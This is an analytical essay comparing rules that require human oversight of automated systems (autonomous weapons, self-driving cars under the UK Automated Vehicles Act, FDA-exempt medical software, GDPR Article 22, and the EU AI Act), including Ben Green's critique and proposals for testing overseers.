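Before the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether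 it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Campaigners called the new mandate "watered-down", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

The compromise doesn't settle what a person would have to do. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. One advantage of such a ban is that it doesn't depend on how alert an operator is. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference said the experts' work would help determine which weapons to ban and which to allow under regulation.

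In the United States, a 2023 Defense Department directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Congressional Research Service has explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The directive also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use, and requires controls that trained operators can understand.

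Suppose one officer approves 40 targets in under seven minutes, spending ten seconds on each. Another spends an hour deciding that a weapon may attack only radar vehicles, within a 2-kilometre square, for 30 minutes, and then lets it select its own targets. The second officer has probably exercised more judgment, even though only the first is in the loop. The directive's word "appropriate" can cover both cases, so the rule is adaptable, but it is hard to say what would violate it.

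The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to account for AI's growing capabilities. Two months earlier the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, which now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the passage is in a chapter about the future, while the official described present practice without promising that it would continue.

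Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to the more basic problem that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Until they do, a government can comply with a rule on autonomous weapons by calling its weapon something else.

### From driver to company on British roads

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is much clearer about who is responsible. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road in order to intervene. The car that needed its driver's constant supervision at the roadworks would not qualify, so its driver would remain responsible for how it drove.

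If a car qualifies, the person in the driving seat may become a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she can't be guilty of offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She still has other duties, such as insuring the car. The company that obtained the car's authorisation is responsible for its driving instead, and regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

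She must still take over when the car prompts her to. The car has to give her enough time, keep driving safely while she gets ready, and handle the situation safely if she doesn't respond. For comparison, a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping generally requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts an emergency stop. A car going 100 kilometres an hour travels 278 metres in that time, which would have been just enough for the driver at the roadworks.

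When a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, perhaps from a distant office. The Act requires the operator to be competent and financially sound, but it sets no limit on how many cars each remote worker may supervise. San Francisco's stalled taxis suggest that licensing rules should require a test of what happens when hundreds of cars request help at once.

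Much of the Act depends on later regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole framework in force in the second half of 2027 and would allow small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026. The pilots fall under a separate permit scheme. A permit can last up to five years, and a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority.

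The Act comes close to meeting the tracing condition, because each company must name an individual who can be prosecuted if the company gives regulators false safety information. It also requires less vigilance from the person in the car than any rule that keeps her watching the road. The drawback is that safety now depends on how well regulators can judge a car before they authorise it, with "careful and competent human drivers" as the minimum standard.

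### A doctor who can check the reasoning

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some medical software from the rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medical devices. To qualify, software that advises a doctor must let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the AI used in breast screening isn't exempt.

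The doctor acts before treatment, sees the reasons and is free to reject the advice. She also needs time to review the software's reasoning before she has to act, so software for emergencies is unlikely to qualify under FDA guidance, which the agency revised in January 2026.

The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the advice, but nobody has to show that she actually reviews it. If she receives 200 recommendations a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take ten hours. The doctors in Pakistan were also free to check ChatGPT's answers, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Language models make the review condition harder to apply, because the reasons a model gives may not explain how it reached its recommendation.

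### Decisions about individuals

European law gives people some protection from decisions that no human has made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives them a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

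The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could have a clerk sign every decision. European data protection authorities wrote in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

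The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how the score worked, and only SCHUFA did. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, a clerk's signature rarely changes the outcome. The ruling is harder to apply if the bank refuses 60, because the court set no threshold.

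Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rule on solely automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, which writes into law the regulators' objection to token human involvement. Whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

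The same Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Since February 2026, organisations in Britain have generally been free to make such decisions unless the decisions use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. For many decisions, a human therefore gets involved only after somebody complains.

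Online platforms in the EU may likewise let software remove a post and involve qualified staff only if the user complains. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether such human involvement brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Its effect depends heavily on how many people complain. If a program wrongly refuses 10,000 people, 5% of them complain and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, only 400 people get a remedy.

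Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Suppliers must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, interpret output, override it and stop the system safely. The design must also let overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A related article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

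These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had delayed them for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 describes the overseer's information and power in more detail than the other rules do. But a supplier can satisfy much of it with good design and documentation, and nobody has to show that overseers catch a given share of errors.

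### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that such policies can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

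Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. He cites much of the research on automation bias that applies to cockpits and control rooms, along with evidence from courts and police forces. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges overrule programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but often to detain people the program would release, and their overrides are harsher for Black defendants. More discretion therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their program's errors.

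Green's second objection is that oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of a program that scores defendants, but allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, since there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change one, the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter.

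Oversight can also shift the blame onto the operator. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers were more responsible than the officers, since they had chosen to use the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

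Green's second objection would still apply even if overseers became much better at their work. If reviewers corrected every false match, people who consider facial recognition unacceptable surveillance would still object to it. The first objection is less secure because it depends on experiments that used particular tools and kinds of review.

### Approval before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want governments to remove human overseers and let algorithms run alone.

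The agency would first check whether any level of accuracy could justify the use. Green believes none could justify police facial recognition. The agency would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that follow a fixed rule. If the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people alone should make it. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm could assist them only if experiments showed that it helped.

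Such an experiment might use 1,000 old cases with known outcomes. If officials alone get 120 wrong, the algorithm alone gets 80 wrong, and officials using the algorithm get 130 wrong, the agency shouldn't adopt the combination, because it is worse than either alone. If the combination instead gets 95 wrong, it is better than officials alone but worse than the algorithm alone. Keeping the officials would then make sense only if the decision needs discretion that the error count doesn't measure.

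After this test, the agency would publish its reasons, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would also have to monitor how staff use the algorithm.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but elected bodies can approve bad systems too. The Dutch parliament shared the blame for the childcare benefits scandal, and a council vote does not protect a minority that most voters distrust. Agencies would also need a pilot on new cases, as in Amsterdam, because experiments on old cases miss errors that nobody recorded.

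Like Green's proposal, Britain's rules for self-driving cars require regulators to approve the machine before it is used, rather than relying on a person who may stop paying attention to catch its mistakes. Approval is easier to apply to cars than to welfare decisions because nearly everyone agrees on what a crash is, while people disagree about which welfare outcomes are errors.

### Designing better oversight

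The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) concedes much of Green's case. It accepts that human oversight can't repair a fundamentally flawed system and may give such a system false legitimacy. It wants public evaluation and approval before a system is used, and outright bans on systems that violate fundamental rights. But it also argues that better design can make overseers more effective.

Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, EDPS says overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge a decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The freedom to overrule was missing in 2020, when Britain's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, but the regulator's outside advisers had no power to change how it used the algorithm.

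In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask similar questions about an overseer's options, data, time and liability. Liability matters even when the overseer has enough time and information. A bank clerk who overrules a program's low credit score will have to explain why to her manager if the borrower doesn't repay, but nobody will find out if she follows the score and refuses a reliable borrower. She therefore has good reason to agree with the program. A bank could reduce this pressure by protecting staff who record a sensible reason for overruling the program.

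Wagner and colleagues want people and machines to complement each other, rather than have people merely approve results. Their article is a short editorial with no data of its own, so it helps identify weak oversight but can't show that stronger oversight works. EDPS offers more practical measures, some of them supported by evidence. For example, overseers can record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, which Green also considers promising, and training can expose them to the machine's actual failures.

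A second reviewer could help too, but only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 40% of errors independently, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If both trust the same misleading explanation, they may miss the same 40%. EDPS therefore suggests that in some settings the two should decide without knowing each other's verdict.

The most useful measure of human oversight comes from airport security. Software occasionally adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a bag and tells the screener afterwards whether she spotted it. This keeps her attentive and measures how well she performs. In Spain, an audit of a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether police trusted the program blindly or had sound reasons to agree with it. An agency could test its overseers as airports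 do, by slipping deliberately wrong recommendations into their work and withdrawing them before they affected anyone. If the overseers caught 20 out of 50, the agency would know that they catch about 40% of such errors.

Tests like this could give Green the evidence he asks for. They are easy to run on benefit claims, but on the road or in combat they would be dangerous outside a simulator. They also cover only the kinds of errors that testers thought to insert. EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs, and I think these should come before more rules that require oversight. Green is right that an agency should have to prove its overseers can do the job, but his evidence doesn't show that no overseer can.

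### What each rule expects of people

None of the rules sets a minimum share of errors that people must catch. The rules assume that the people they rely on have the following abilities.

| Rule | Who acts, and when | Information and power | Abilities the rule presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomous weapons (2023) | Senior officials before development and use; commanders and operators when they use the weapon | Test results and understandable controls; power to set limits and deactivate the weapon | Predicting how the weapon will behave in conditions that may differ from its tests |
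| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with a user-in-charge | The person in the driving seat, when the car asks | A clear request and time to respond; power to take over | Noticing the request, understanding the traffic and driving well after a period of not watching |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, without a user-in-charge | A licensed operator, during the journey | Information from the car; power to respond to problems | Detecting problems from a distance and helping many cars at once |
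| FDA exemption for software that advises doctors | A doctor, before treatment | The basis for the recommendation; full power to reject it | Finding time to check the reasoning and recognising a plausible but wrong explanation |
| GDPR Article 22 | An official before the decision, or a reviewer after a complaint | Enough to reach a real judgment; power to change the outcome | Judging the case independently of the score; for the person affected, knowing how to complain |
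| UK test of "meaningful human involvement" (2025) | Someone involved in the decision, or a reviewer afterwards | Not specified in detail; power to influence or change the outcome | Making a real difference to the decision despite profiling; for the person affected, contesting it |
| AI Act Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Trained overseers, while the system is in use | The system's limits and how to interpret its output; power to override or stop it | Staying alert, noticing anomalies, resisting automation bias and knowing when to intervene |
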